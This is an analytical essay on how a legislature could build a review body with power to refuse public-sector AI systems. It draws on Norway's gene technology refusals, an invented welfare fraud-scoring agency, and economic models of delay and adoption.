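The 13 refusals are weaker evidence for the wider criteria than they appear, because environmental risk contributed to some of them. Seeds of modified oilseed rape, for example, can spill during transport and grow wild. But in 2017 the government banned a modified maize on ethical grounds, which a regulator limited to safety could not have done.

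### Pressure to narrow the Norwegian test

Even under this law, debate can return to technical questions. In 2017 the Biotechnology Advisory Board began a public consultation on updating the Act for gene editing, which can make small, precise changes to an organism's DNA. It then proposed sorting organisms into levels, with lighter requirements for changes that could arise naturally or through ordinary breeding, and the full procedure for changes that cross the boundary between species.

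In their 2021 article *Public Consultation on Proposed Revisions to Norway's Gene Technology Act*, Kjeldaas, Antonsen and colleagues analysed how the Board had framed the consultation and what became of the responses. They found that the Board had favoured technical matters and reduced wider social concerns to definitions of technology, and that questions about culture and ethics were marginalised.

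This resembles Evans's account of American bioethics commissions, but here the law expressly told officials to consider ends. The finding depends on how the researchers interpreted the documents. The Board also had a reasonable motive, since it makes little sense to put a plant through years of review because of a mutation that a breeder could have produced without gene editing. But the size of a genetic change does not show who will benefit from the plant. A small edit could make a crop resistant to a weedkiller, while a gene from another species might protect a poor farmer's harvest from disease.

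An official committee reviewed the Act in 2023. Some members wanted easier approval for certain gene-edited organisms, while others wanted to keep stricter assessment. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the rules on genetically modified organisms. If Norway adopted the same exemption, its officials would no longer have occasion to consider the social benefit of those plants, even if the Act's criteria stayed unchanged.

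### Why Norway refuses more often

The difference comes partly from the tests. A British minister weighs the total benefit against the harm, so one large advantage can make up for several drawbacks. Norway's Act gives officials several separate reasons to refuse, so they can reject a useful crop because it is bad for farm workers abroad, or a harmless one because it does nothing for sustainable development.

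The two regimes also make their decisions at different stages. British ministers approve a reactor in principle, knowing that other authorities can still stop it, change it or limit it to a suitable site. When Norway allows the import of a modified grain, the grain can go on sale. The gas meter fits this pattern because the energy secretary refused it under the same regulations as the reactors, but when few later checks remained.

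Perhaps the most important difference is what the government would lose by refusing. British ministers wanted new reactors to meet their climate targets and had already put public money into one. Norway grows no modified crops commercially, its consumers and farmers have tended to be wary of them, and its fish farms have been able to buy feed made from ordinary soya. Norway could refuse modified grain without going short of food. British officials were in a similar position with the gas meter, because energy companies could install another kind.

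How cases arrive probably matters too. A British applicant chooses to apply, pays for the work and can withdraw if officials seem doubtful. Many of Norway's cases arose because a company had sought approval across the EU, whether or not it cared much about selling in Norway. Such a company has less reason to redesign its product or gather evidence that Norwegians need it.

The two refusal rates therefore cannot show which country judges better. The samples are small, at four reactor designs and 18 modified organisms, and nobody knows what the 13 rejected organisms would have done in Norway, where some might have been useful. The records do show that a legal duty to weigh benefits can lead to a real refusal, but the clearest examples involve products the government could easily do without.

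## How an AI review could be built to answer yes or no

A legislature that wanted a test of warrant for AI, like Britain's for radiation or Norway's for modified crops, would have to decide seven things: which systems come under review, when they are reviewed, who states their purpose, which alternatives reviewers consider, what test they apply, how much power they have and how long their decisions last. A careless choice on any of these could leave the question of warrant out of the review again. The invented benefits agency can illustrate this. It wants to score 10,000 claims a year, and expects to find the same 450 faulty claims with 800 investigations instead of 1,000.

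### Which systems to review

A law that covered only automatic decisions would miss the agency's model, which merely advises caseworkers. Yet people who can overrule an algorithm don't always feel able to. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that Idaho officials hearing appeals against an algorithm's benefit cuts would say that questioning its results was "beyond my authority and my expertise". A law limited to machine learning would let the agency escape it by switching to a crude checklist. Pulitzer Center reports that Amsterdam and Leiden once assessed welfare applicants with a scorecard whose risk factors included education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender.

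A better trigger for review is what a system does to people. Any method of ranking claimants for investigation would then be covered, whether it used a neural network or was done on paper.

That would bring in a great many systems, so reviewers would need a way to sort them. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) suggest some criteria in *Against Predictive Optimization*, which examines systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They argue that such a system needs more justification if a government runs it, if people can't go elsewhere, if the consequences are severe, and if it hands out burdens rather than opportunities. A travel agency that predicts who may want a holiday, and shows them advertisements, needs little justification. The fraud score needs a lot because it meets all four criteria. For example, claimants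 can't go to another benefits agency, and an investigation is a burden.

The legislature must also choose between judging a whole class of uses once and judging each project. One decision about scoring claimants would treat people in neighbouring towns alike and address the combined effect of many local systems. A single decision also suits tools that no amount of engineering could make work, such as Raji and colleagues' example of software meant to infer criminality from a person's appearance. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) argues that lawmakers need not name such uses, because general rules about whether AI systems work would probably cover them.

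Whether a fraud score is worth having depends largely on local facts, such as the quality of the agency's records and how its investigators treat people. The legislature could therefore keep three lists: uses it forbids, uses it allows, and uses that need a decision each time. The agency's model would probably belong on the third. Someone would still have to count the approvals every few years, or their combined effect would go unnoticed.

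### Before the contract

Refusing an AI system becomes harder as an agency commits more money to it. Raji and colleagues cite an account of Indiana, where a $1.4 billion contract led the governor to persist with an automated welfare system that increased denials by 54%. The AI Now Institute, a research group, has proposed a review before an agency makes any formal agreement. According to the Social Science Research Council, this review would give other officials and the public a chance to examine the technology.

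*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting the discussion even earlier, when a project is only an idea. Over eight months, the researchers worked with 32 people from four American public agencies and three community advocacy groups. They produced 132 questions for agency staff to discuss before deciding whether to build an AI system. Of these, 52 concern goals and intended use, 38 society and the law, 18 data and modelling, and 24 the organisation's ability to look after the system.

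One participant's team was in much the same position as the invented agency's data scientists. Its leaders wanted an algorithm to help choose fraud investigations, and the team tried to "get them away from this" because it would wrongly flag too many people. An AI developer, perhaps describing the same request, remembered leaders who wanted to find fraud where nobody yet suspected any. The developer thought they saw it as a "cool thing we could do", although it would have produced more referrals than anyone could investigate. These employees had spotted the problem but had to persuade the people who wanted the model, whereas an early review would let them report it to someone else.

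Reviewers who decide early, however, have little evidence. Drug regulators therefore decide more than once. An American company must clear its plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people, and needs the FDA's approval before it sells the drug. Reviewers of the benefits agency's project could similarly decide once on its purpose and alternatives, while the proposal is still a few pages long, and again after a limited trial. In Amsterdam, the early decision could have dealt with the Participation Council's objection to profiling applicants, and the later one with the bias that appeared only in the pilot.

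If a vendor is building the model, reviewers also depend on what the vendor tells them. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, advises regulators to learn how companies develop products and to find the "pause points" at which a company can hand over information. Reviewers are likely to get better answers if they ask when engineers are already writing up test results than if they ask at random times.

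### Who says what the project is for

If the agency asks for permission "to deploy a fraud model", it excludes everything that isn't a model, much as the plan for a cargo hub in Toledo excluded every other city. A request "to reduce wrong payments" would also allow a clearer form or more caseworkers. It would change what counts as success too, because underpayments are also wrong payments, so a project to find people who are owed money would serve the same purpose.

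Someone other than the applicant should therefore write the purpose, after hearing from the agency and its claimants. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes something similar for AI in public spaces. Before deploying a high-impact system, a city would have to have a "co-framing charter" that states the system's objectives, non-objectives and forbidden uses, and who can seek redress. For the benefits agency, a non-objective might be reducing the number of people who receive benefits, and a forbidden use might be passing the scores to the police.

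A purpose can also be too broad. If it were "to reduce poverty", reviewers could reject every anti-fraud project by arguing that the money would do more good if spent on higher benefits, which the agency has no authority to pay. A workable purpose would allow at least one option without AI and exclude options the agency could not carry out.

A review also needs more than good wording. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check gives broad aims, such as preventing debt and keeping welfare affordable. Many measures could serve those aims, but the algorithm is the only one the entry describes.

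An elected council can set the purpose of a welfare system, and the reviewers can judge whether the project serves that purpose better than the alternatives do. This is the best reply to critics of this kind of review, who object that nobody elected the reviewers to decide what the system is for. Officials routinely apply purposes that legislators have written.

In practice, the two jobs are harder to separate. Reviewers who weigh 200 needless investigations against 10,000 suspicion scores are making a value judgment, even if someone else chose the goal. Legislators often leave a law's purpose vague because they could not agree on it. Reviewers then have to decide the purpose themselves or send the question back to the legislators. Sending it back takes longer but leaves the decision with people voters can remove.

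### Models with no single purpose

A general-purpose model might draft letters for one customer and help another design proteins. For many harms, a review that begins with a purpose should therefore examine each use instead of the model. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, although doctors may prescribe it for others. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that by May 2024 the FDA had also authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI or machine learning. If the benefits agency built its score on a general model, it would apply for permission to score claimants. The same rule would cover caseworkers who paste claims into a chatbot and ask which ones look suspicious, although reviewers might never find out about this use.

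This does not help when the people who would cause harm never apply. A criminal who wants a model to find weaknesses in a hospital's software won't submit a statement of purpose, so the last good opportunity to refuse is before the developer releases the model. *Certified Safe* urges governments to consider requiring approval for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and lists steps they should take first.

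Drug regulators can rely on trials that measure a particular outcome in particular patients. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) explains why comparable evidence is hard to get for general-purpose AI. Representative tests are difficult to design, and some faults appear only in real use. Models have improved enormously since then, so a tester would have even more to measure. An approval system for frontier models is therefore likely to test whether a model is safe enough and simply assume its benefits.

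Reviewers could narrow the question of benefits by comparing a new model with those people already have. They could consider what users would lose if the release waited six months, or if the developer offered the riskiest abilities only to vetted customers. Users would lose little if the model is slightly better at office work and much better at breaking into computers, but patients might lose a lot if it would greatly speed up the search for new medicines. This is a proper no-build comparison, and it doesn't require adding up the value of every possible use. It would still be a rough judgment, and much of the evidence would come from the developer.

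### Comparing the alternatives

Reviewers need alternatives to compare with the model. In *Yea or Nay*, Liu and Xiao propose treating public AI projects like other policy questions and asking whether AI should be considered at all. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds that the comparison should be between options an institution could carry out in that setting, including continuing as before.

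Suppose that 450 in 10,000 claims are faulty, and that the agency tries out a clearer form and has caseworkers phone claimants about apparent mistakes before referring anyone for investigation. The trial suggests that this would prevent 150 of the 450 errors, and that caseworkers would find the other 300 with 650 investigations. The agency could instead investigate 800 claims chosen at random. The table shows what each option would achieve in a year.

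| Option | People scored | Investigations | Errors found or prevented | Honest people investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 0 | 1,000 | 450 | 550 |
| The model | 10,000 | 800 | 450 | 350 |
| Clearer form and phone calls | 0 | 650 | 450 | 350 |
| Random checks | 0 | 800 | 36 | 764 |

Random checks are a form of lottery, which Wang and colleagues recommend for some decisions because it makes clear how little anyone can predict. Lotteries work well for sharing a scarce opportunity among qualified people, but poorly for finding faulty claims. Random checks would still treat everyone alike and give the agency an unbiased estimate of its error rate.

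Wang and colleagues also suggest returning to simple categories that anyone can understand. For example, the agency could check every claim in which the stated rent is higher than the stated income. Claimants would know the rule and could argue about it in public, as Americans argued about which groups should get the first COVID-19 vaccines. But dishonest claimants would know it too, and well-organised groups might lobby for exemptions.

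Comparing options on equal terms also means examining the alternatives as critically as the model. Options without AI can be intrusive too. Until 2007, Amsterdam's welfare department sent someone to the home of every applicant. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked the journalists who investigated Smart Check, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" The question is fair, and a review should respond by testing caseworkers for bias too, as Amsterdam did. The city then repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process.

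An agency that wants a model has little reason to develop a strong alternative to it. Frontline staff may be the best people to develop one, since they know, for example, which parts of a form confuse claimants. Some of the frontline workers who spoke to Kawakami and colleagues wanted to meet separately first and put their concerns in writing, because many social workers avoid confrontation. Managers would find it harder to ignore a written alternative from such a meeting than a spoken objection.

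### Whether the model works

Raji and colleagues argue that reviewers should find out whether a system works before they discuss its ethics, because if it doesn't, they have nothing to weigh. Their study drew on 283 incidents in which a system's own failure had reportedly caused harm. One of their examples is Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. Brian Russell, one of the people flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

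This is a good place to begin because people with opposite views of the welfare system can agree that a model shouldn't accuse the wrong people. The test is still needed despite advances in AI since 2022, because a more powerful model can't recover facts about fraud that the agency never recorded.

The test can also burden claimants. The agency's records cover only claims that caseworkers already found suspicious, so reviewers can learn little from them about how the model would treat ordinary claims. To find out, the agency could investigate 200 claims chosen at random. About nine would be faulty. The other 191 claimants would be investigated needlessly, nearly as many people as the model is supposed to spare in a year. That may be worth doing once if the model then spares 200 people every year, but reviewers should count those investigations as part of the project.

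The agency should also claim only the benefits it has measured. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* distinguishes between improving an outcome and correctly identifying something about a person. If needless investigations fall by 200, the agency can count that as a benefit, but it can't conclude from that that people with high scores are dishonest.

### Three tests of warrant

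A system that works may still not be worth having. Reviewers could judge it by its net benefit, by whether it is necessary, or by whether it serves the public interest, and they can reach different answers from the same facts depending on which test they use.

Under a net-benefit test, the agency must show that its model would do more good than harm. Compared with current practice, the model spares 200 people an investigation and gives 10,000 people a score. If all else is equal, the model passes if the benefit of sparing one person an investigation outweighs the harm of scoring 50. Many people would accept that trade, especially if investigators visit homes and delay payments. Others would say that the state should not treat 50 people as suspects to save one from inconvenience. They disagree about how to weigh being investigated against being scored, and arithmetic can't settle that.

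The model fails a necessity test because the clearer form and phone calls deal with just as many errors and trouble the same number of honest people, without scoring anybody. If the form had made no difference in the trial, perhaps because most of the errors were deliberate, the model might have been necessary. The agency could also argue that the phone calls cost too much, so the law would have to set a limit on how much more an option can cost and still count as an alternative.

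A project can also be necessary and still do more harm than good. For example, the agency might want to monitor all 10,000 claimants' bank accounts to catch the 20 people a year who hide a second income. If nothing else would catch them, the monitoring is necessary for that purpose, but it exposes the spending of 9,980 others. European data protection law guards against this by requiring processing to be proportionate as well as necessary.

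The comparison reviewers choose matters as much as the name of the test. If they compare the model with the new form instead of current practice, its net benefit disappears, because the only remaining difference is that the model scores people. A net-benefit test is therefore close to a necessity test when the model is compared with the best alternative, but easy to pass when it is compared with a bad status quo.

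A public-interest test is the broadest. Reviewers could consider whether honest people would stop applying for benefits if they knew about the scores, or whether visible checks would make taxpayers more willing to support the system. They could refuse a model that passed the other tests, or approve one that failed them. This freedom lets them consider what people care about, but it makes their decisions hard to predict and hard for a court to check. The test suits elected politicians better than a panel of experts.

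### Who has to prove it

Often nobody knows the relevant facts. If no one has tried the clearer form, for example, the review's answer depends on who has the burden of proof. The agency might have to try the form before it could have the model, or claimants might have to show that the form would work, even though they can't see the agency's records and have no staff to run a trial.

Wang and colleagues want developers to carry the burden. They collected 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 systems that might fit their definition and studied eight consequential ones, including tools that predict reoffending, child maltreatment and job performance. Against each they tested seven objections:

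- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The data may not measure what the decision-maker cares about.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the system is used on.
- Nobody can predict many social outcomes accurately.
- Technical changes can't fix unequal performance between groups.
- A proper appeals process uses up the time the system was supposed to save.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

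Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. They conclude that readers should presume such systems illegitimate unless the developer can answer the objections, and they provide 27 questions to help readers check this.

The agency's model does not quite fit their definition, because a claim is already right or wrong when the model scores it. The objection about unpredictable futures is therefore much weaker, but the others still apply. For instance, the agency's records show whom investigators caught, and an appeals process would take caseworkers' time. Wang and colleagues accept that the boundaries are blurred, and use a Dutch algorithm for detecting benefit fraud as one of their own examples.

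Eight cases chosen for their importance can't show that every future system will fail. Some of the evidence was also indirect, as the study acknowledges. But a simpler reason to put the burden of proof on the agency is that it has the data and wants the power. The drawback is that a heavy burden protects current practice, which the agency may never have had to justify. The law could correct for this by making the agency publish the same evidence about its caseworkers and by requiring less proof when a mistake would be easy to reverse.

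Wang and colleagues also judge these systems against their developers' own promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A developer who answered all seven objections would have shown that the system does its task as intended, but reviewers would still have to decide whether the task should be done at all.

### When applicants learn the right answers

People learn how to fill in any form, including one about whether to build an AI system. *The 3D Model of Ethical AI Practice* includes a template whose first page is headed "Whether to build it?" There, the project's own team considers whether the benefits outweigh the costs and completes the sentence "We should/should not…". A conscientious team might learn something from this, but a team that has already promised the model to its director will write "should".

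Selbst argues that companies will always have some discretion in impact assessments, and that regulators need their cooperation, because much of the information needed to assess a project is known only to the people building it. Giving reviewers the power to refuse a project may make that cooperation harder to get, since applicants have more to lose by being honest. The designers of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review preferred coaching to judging partly for that reason.

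Reviewers can discourage false answers, a problem that better questions won't solve. The agency predicts 800 investigations and 450 faulty claims. Reviewers could write those numbers into the approval, publish them and let the approval lapse if the real results are much worse, which would give the agency a reason to estimate honestly. Someone else could also write the parts of the application that are easiest to slant, such as the purpose and the alternatives. When buying from private vendors, a public agency can refuse any system it can't inspect, as *The urban right to AI* recommends.

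None of this would catch a competent applicant who hides an unfavourable test. Reviewers would also need access to the applicant's test records, and applicants would need to face penalties for withholding them.

### Advice, veto and override

If the reviewers can only advise, the agency may treat their objections as suggestions for improving the model, as Amsterdam did with the Participation Council's. If they have a final veto, a few appointed people could end a programme that voters want. A veto that elected politicians can override avoids both problems. After a refusal, the agency could proceed only if the elected council voted to allow it, in public and with written reasons.

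An override also helps when people disagree about values. Kawakami and colleagues first planned to require participants to agree on a recommendation before a project could proceed. The agency staff and advocates they consulted considered this impractical because colleagues have different values and goals, so the final version only asks for a record of the main counterarguments and the response to each. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) likewise recommends keeping a log of arguments, judgments and counter-judgments. Reviewers could vote and publish both sides' arguments, so that council members would see that the panel had split over whether to score claimants rather than over the model's accuracy.

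Individuals can also have mixed views. Chappidi and Singh mention research by Mun and colleagues on how members of the public view decisions not to develop AI tools. Participants wanted to avoid using technology for its own sake but worried about losing its benefits. A review can make someone responsible for resolving that conflict in a particular case, though it can't remove the conflict itself. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that in public-sector AI, giving reasons, letting people participate and allowing review matter as much as accuracy and efficiency.

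The strongest objection to an override is that councils might use it whenever a crackdown on fraud was popular. Claimants are a minority, and many voters will never need benefits. A public vote would still improve on what happened in Amsterdam, where the council had no vote before the pilot. But it would not protect an unpopular group, so courts would need the power to strike down an approval that violated claimants' rights.

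### Leaving the question to legislatures, buyers or courts

A new review body may be unnecessary, since other institutions can already stop a project. Legislatures have the best claim to decide which purposes are acceptable, and they can ban a use. They could also come to rely on a review body to avoid difficult votes, as they have sometimes relied on bioethics commissions. But they can't examine every fraud model, and a general law leaves many cases for someone else to decide. If legislatures decided on classes of systems and a review body judged individual systems, subject to an override, legislators would have the choices they are best placed to make.

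Buyers routinely decide whether a product is worth having, and Raji and colleagues recommend that buyers set performance requirements in their contracts. Buyers have a strong reason to be careful, since the cancer centre MD Anderson reportedly spent $62 million on IBM's Watson without getting results. But a careful buyer is protecting itself rather than the claimants it scores. Amsterdam also developed Smart Check largely in-house, so for most of the project there was no purchase to scrutinise.

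Courts can protect people whom neither voters nor buyers care about. From 2014 the Dutch government used a secret algorithm called SyRI to look for possible welfare fraud by combining personal data from different databases. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had both raised major objections. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) describes how civil rights activists challenged SyRI in court and won. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance with people's right to a private life. Vervloesem adds that the case led public organisations to think about less repressive alternatives.

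That is close to a judgment about whether the system was warranted, and an existing institution made it. But it came in 2020, about six years after the system began, and only because activists were able to sue.

American consumer law offers other ways to stop a system that doesn't do what its seller claims. Raji and colleagues list several, including Federal Trade Commission action against misleading claims and lawsuits over broken warranties. They point out that such cases become much easier when a product doesn't work. But these remedies give little help to people who object to a fraud score that works as advertised.

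The case for a separate review is therefore strongest for a fairly small group of systems, those that a public body builds or buys to use on people who can't go elsewhere. The market offers these people no protection, a lawsuit usually comes late, and the legislature may not know the project exists.

### Yes, no or for three years

A review could approve an AI system provisionally instead of permanently approving or refusing it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests that public bodies adopt a sunset clause for AI that makes decisions about people. They would evaluate the system after, say, three years and consider abolishing it if the results were disappointing or the risks too great.

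A stricter version would end the permission automatically unless the agency applied again. An agency that only has to "consider" abolition can do so briefly and keep using the model. By then it may also have dismissed the caseworkers who used to choose the investigations. Arkansas faced a similar problem when it had to train human assessors in a hurry. A time-limited approval should therefore require the agency to keep enough trained staff to manage without the model.

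During those three years, the agency would also have to check some of the claims that the model doesn't flag, or it would never learn about the faulty ones that the model misses. Checking a small random sample would reveal some of them, though it would also lead to more needless investigations.

A change of use should reopen an approval early. *The urban right to AI* proposes that a city should need fresh authorisation to use a system for new decisions, new groups of people or new objectives. The benefits agency would then have to apply again to score housing claims, or to use the scores to decide whose payments to delay. Reviewers might also reopen the decision if investigations rose instead of falling, or if another agency showed that a clearer form worked just as well.

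Reviewers who refuse a model should state their grounds, because the grounds determine what could change the decision. If they refuse it because the agency has tested it only on old investigations, a proper trial would be a reason to reconsider. If they refuse it because the new form does the same job, the agency could return with evidence that the form has failed. But if the elected council has decided that the state should not give every claimant a suspicion score, a more accurate model would not be a reason to reconsider, and the agency would have to persuade the council to change its mind.

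## What a power to refuse would cost

A review body that can refuse AI systems will sometimes refuse good ones. It will also delay the projects it approves, and somebody has to pay for the reviewers and the paperwork. Some developers will take their projects elsewhere, and established companies may learn to use the review against newcomers. In return, the review may prevent harm, and some developers may not submit bad proposals because they expect a refusal.

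### A break-even rule

Suppose a national reviewer considers fraud models proposed by benefits agencies, many of them much larger than the invented one. Some of the models would do more good than harm, and the rest are unwarranted. The review is worth having if

p·s·L > (1 − p)·[f·B + (1 − f)·D] + C

The left side is the average harm avoided per proposal. It multiplies the share of proposals that are unwarranted (p), the share of those that reviewers catch (s) and the loss each would cause (L). The right side is the average cost per proposal. Reviewers wrongly refuse a share (f) of good projects, each worth B, and delay the rest, at a cost of D each. Reviewing each proposal, good or bad, also costs C.

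All the figures in this example are invented. Reviewers catch 60% of unwarranted projects, each of which would have caused a loss of £20m. They also refuse 5% of good projects, worth £10m each, and delay costs each good project they approve £0.5m. A review costs £0.75m, about what the UK environment department spends on a justification application for a reactor.

The review then saves an average of £12m on each unwarranted proposal and loses an average of £0.975m on each good one, £0.5m from wrongful refusals and £0.475m from delay. It breaks even when about 13% of proposals are unwarranted. If 20 in 100 are unwarranted, it avoids £240m of harm at a cost of £153m. If only 10 are, it avoids £120m at a cost of about £163m, and the country would be better off without it.

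| Change to the figures | Break-even share of unwarranted proposals |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Reviewers refuse 10% of good projects, not 5% | 16% |
| Delay costs £1m, not £0.5m | 16% |
| The applicant also spends £0.75m on the review | 19% |
| Reviewers catch 30% of unwarranted projects, not 60% | 25% |
| Each unwarranted project would cause a loss of £1m, not £20m | None: the review always costs more than it saves |

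In this example, halving the share of bad projects that reviewers catch does more damage than doubling the share of good projects they refuse. A reviewer who approves nearly everything out of caution can therefore do more harm than a stricter one who refuses more good projects.

The last row matters because other people also stop bad projects. Amsterdam ended Smart Check after a pilot, so an earlier refusal could have saved only part of the roughly €500,000 the city spent and prevented only the harm done by then. Ending the pilot already prevented any harm the model might have done over ten years. A full review makes most sense for systems that could do a lot of damage before anyone else stops them.

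A quick first screening would also reduce the cost. If it cost £50,000 per proposal and sent a quarter of proposals to full review, the average cost per proposal would fall from £750,000 to about £240,000. Most good projects would avoid the delay of a full review. But screeners would have to recognise the bad projects from a few pages.

### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows what share of AI proposals is unwarranted, and the databases of abandoned systems cannot supply the figure.

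A review can also change the share of proposals that are unwarranted. Suppose the share is 20% when the review begins and falls to 8% because agencies stop submitting the worst ones. Someone who applied the rule to the remaining proposals would conclude that the review was a waste of money. If the government then abolished it, agencies might start submitting the bad proposals again.

The prospect of regulation can discourage good projects too. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites research in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after the prospect of extended product liability arose. This research concerned the threat of lawsuits rather than a review, and fewer patents do not necessarily mean fewer treatments. Still, a count of refusals would miss any projects whose inventors were discouraged from applying.

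The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. If a fraud model saves taxpayers £20m and costs claimants £20m, the two cancel out. A legislature might reasonably decide that a pound lost by someone living on benefits matters more than a pound saved by the average taxpayer. If it counted the harm from unwarranted projects double, the break-even share in the example would fall from 13% to about 7%. People who think the state should never score its claimants would object to valuing the scoring in money at all.

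### When waiting is worth something

Delay can be valuable if harm would be hard to undo and people might learn about it in the meantime, but the rule counts delay only as a drawback. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of whether to delay.

Each sector of their imaginary economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks, and some sectors that had switched could not then switch back. The damage would be greater if the technology had become more capable.

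A planner who cares about total welfare should switch a sector when

immediate gain in output > μ·λ·η × loss if the sector is stuck

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss includes the output the old technology would have produced and the continuing damage from the new one, with less weight on later years. As time passes without a disaster, the planner becomes more optimistic and switches more sectors.

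In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to about 8%. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The planner takes about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

Faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. A technology that improves faster would do more damage if it went wrong, and because more of its benefits lie in the distant future, a few years' delay sacrifices a smaller share of them. This holds only if a disaster's damage to a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. When the possible damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

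The model gives a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish a timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. They assumed that damage would be between one and five times a sector's output, and that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. They call the work a first attempt and advise readers to interpret it with caution.

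They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this "lab learning" and argues that people discover some harms only through use. For example, a laboratory test might show that AI makes essays harder to mark, but not whether pupils would lose motivation or whether personal tutoring would make up for that over several years.

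In an invented example simplified from Gans's model, a tool brings £1m of benefits a year, but there is a 30% chance that it also does £4m of damage a year. On average, it loses £0.2m a year.

Suppose that a year of full use would reveal whether the tool is harmful, and that its owner could then withdraw it. Trying it would be worthwhile, because a 70% chance of gaining £1m in the second year outweighs an expected loss of £0.2m in the first. The total expected gain is £0.5m. Waiting a year would teach the owner nothing unless laboratory tests could reveal the same facts in that time. In that case, waiting would be better, with an expected gain of £0.7m, because nobody would suffer the damage in the meantime. If the owner could not withdraw the tool, using it fully for two years would bring an expected loss of £0.4m.

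The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best early rate of adoption in Gans's model. Before learning anything, an optimist expects the benefits to exceed the harm, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| How people learn about harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
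| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; no change for pessimists |

A pessimist may adopt faster because a limited start could bring good news that waiting would not. But Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to use, so a tiny trial reveals almost nothing. If a trial in one office can reveal most of what matters, as it often can with software, there is less reason to adopt quickly.

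The invented benefits agency could measure its model's error rate on a random sample of claims before any caseworker saw a score. To find out whether honest people stop applying when they know about the scores, it would probably have to use them. The agency could switch the model off in an afternoon, but the effects of adopting it may be irreversible for a claimant who is evicted after a wrongly delayed payment.

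*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers both learning through use and learning through time. It recommends a cap on how fast a company may expand a technology, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The company may know more than the regulator and may not bear all the harm. If it expands more slowly than the cap allows, it probably has a reason to worry, and the public benefits from its caution. In the paper's model, no other policy guarantees a better worst-case result.

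For the benefits agency, a speed limit might mean scoring 500 claims at first, then 2,000, and all 10,000 only if the earlier results were good. This would reduce both the harm from a bad approval and the loss from delaying a good project. It would require a regulator that could measure the harm and was willing to keep the limit in place.

### How long reviews take

The best figures on delay come from environmental review in the United States. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements. The median time from notice of intent to final statement was 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Agencies completed 41% of the 2024 statements within two years, the legal limit since 2023 unless an agency extends it. A few older statements took more than 13 years.

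These times include pauses, some of which had nothing to do with the review, such as a developer running out of money. The Council did not try to identify the causes of delay. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause. To measure the delay a review adds, researchers would need to know how long similar projects take without one.

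Most federal actions never need a full statement. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, analysed about 32,000 energy-related reviews and found that agencies used categorical exclusions, the lightest form of review, for 91% of them. The data came mostly from two agencies and had gaps for several others. The study was a project of the Clean Air Task Force, which campaigns for zero-emission energy. Zapatka and Landau point out that a few large projects can matter more than thousands of small ones, so the 91% does not mean that review has little effect.

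Zapatka and Landau also found that a study of one site was typically quicker if an agency could build on an earlier study of the whole programme, though their comparison leaves out the time the earlier study took. An AI reviewer could save time in the same way by deciding once how to assess fraud scores and then examining only what differs in each town. This would save time overall only if enough towns applied.

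Agencies can also work much faster when a government wants them to. According to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026), agencies have adopted 195 categorical exclusions since January 2025, and the Department of the Interior can use emergency procedures to issue permits for energy and mining projects in under 28 days. The White House offers no evidence on whether these quicker decisions were as good as slower ones.

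Since July 2025, applicants have also been able to pay for a faster review. The *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026) lists a change in the law that promises an impact statement within one year to applicants who pay 125% of its cost. An applicant who pays shows that an earlier decision is worth at least the extra money to them, which helps in estimating the cost of delay. But a rich company can afford the fee more easily than a small one with an equally good project.

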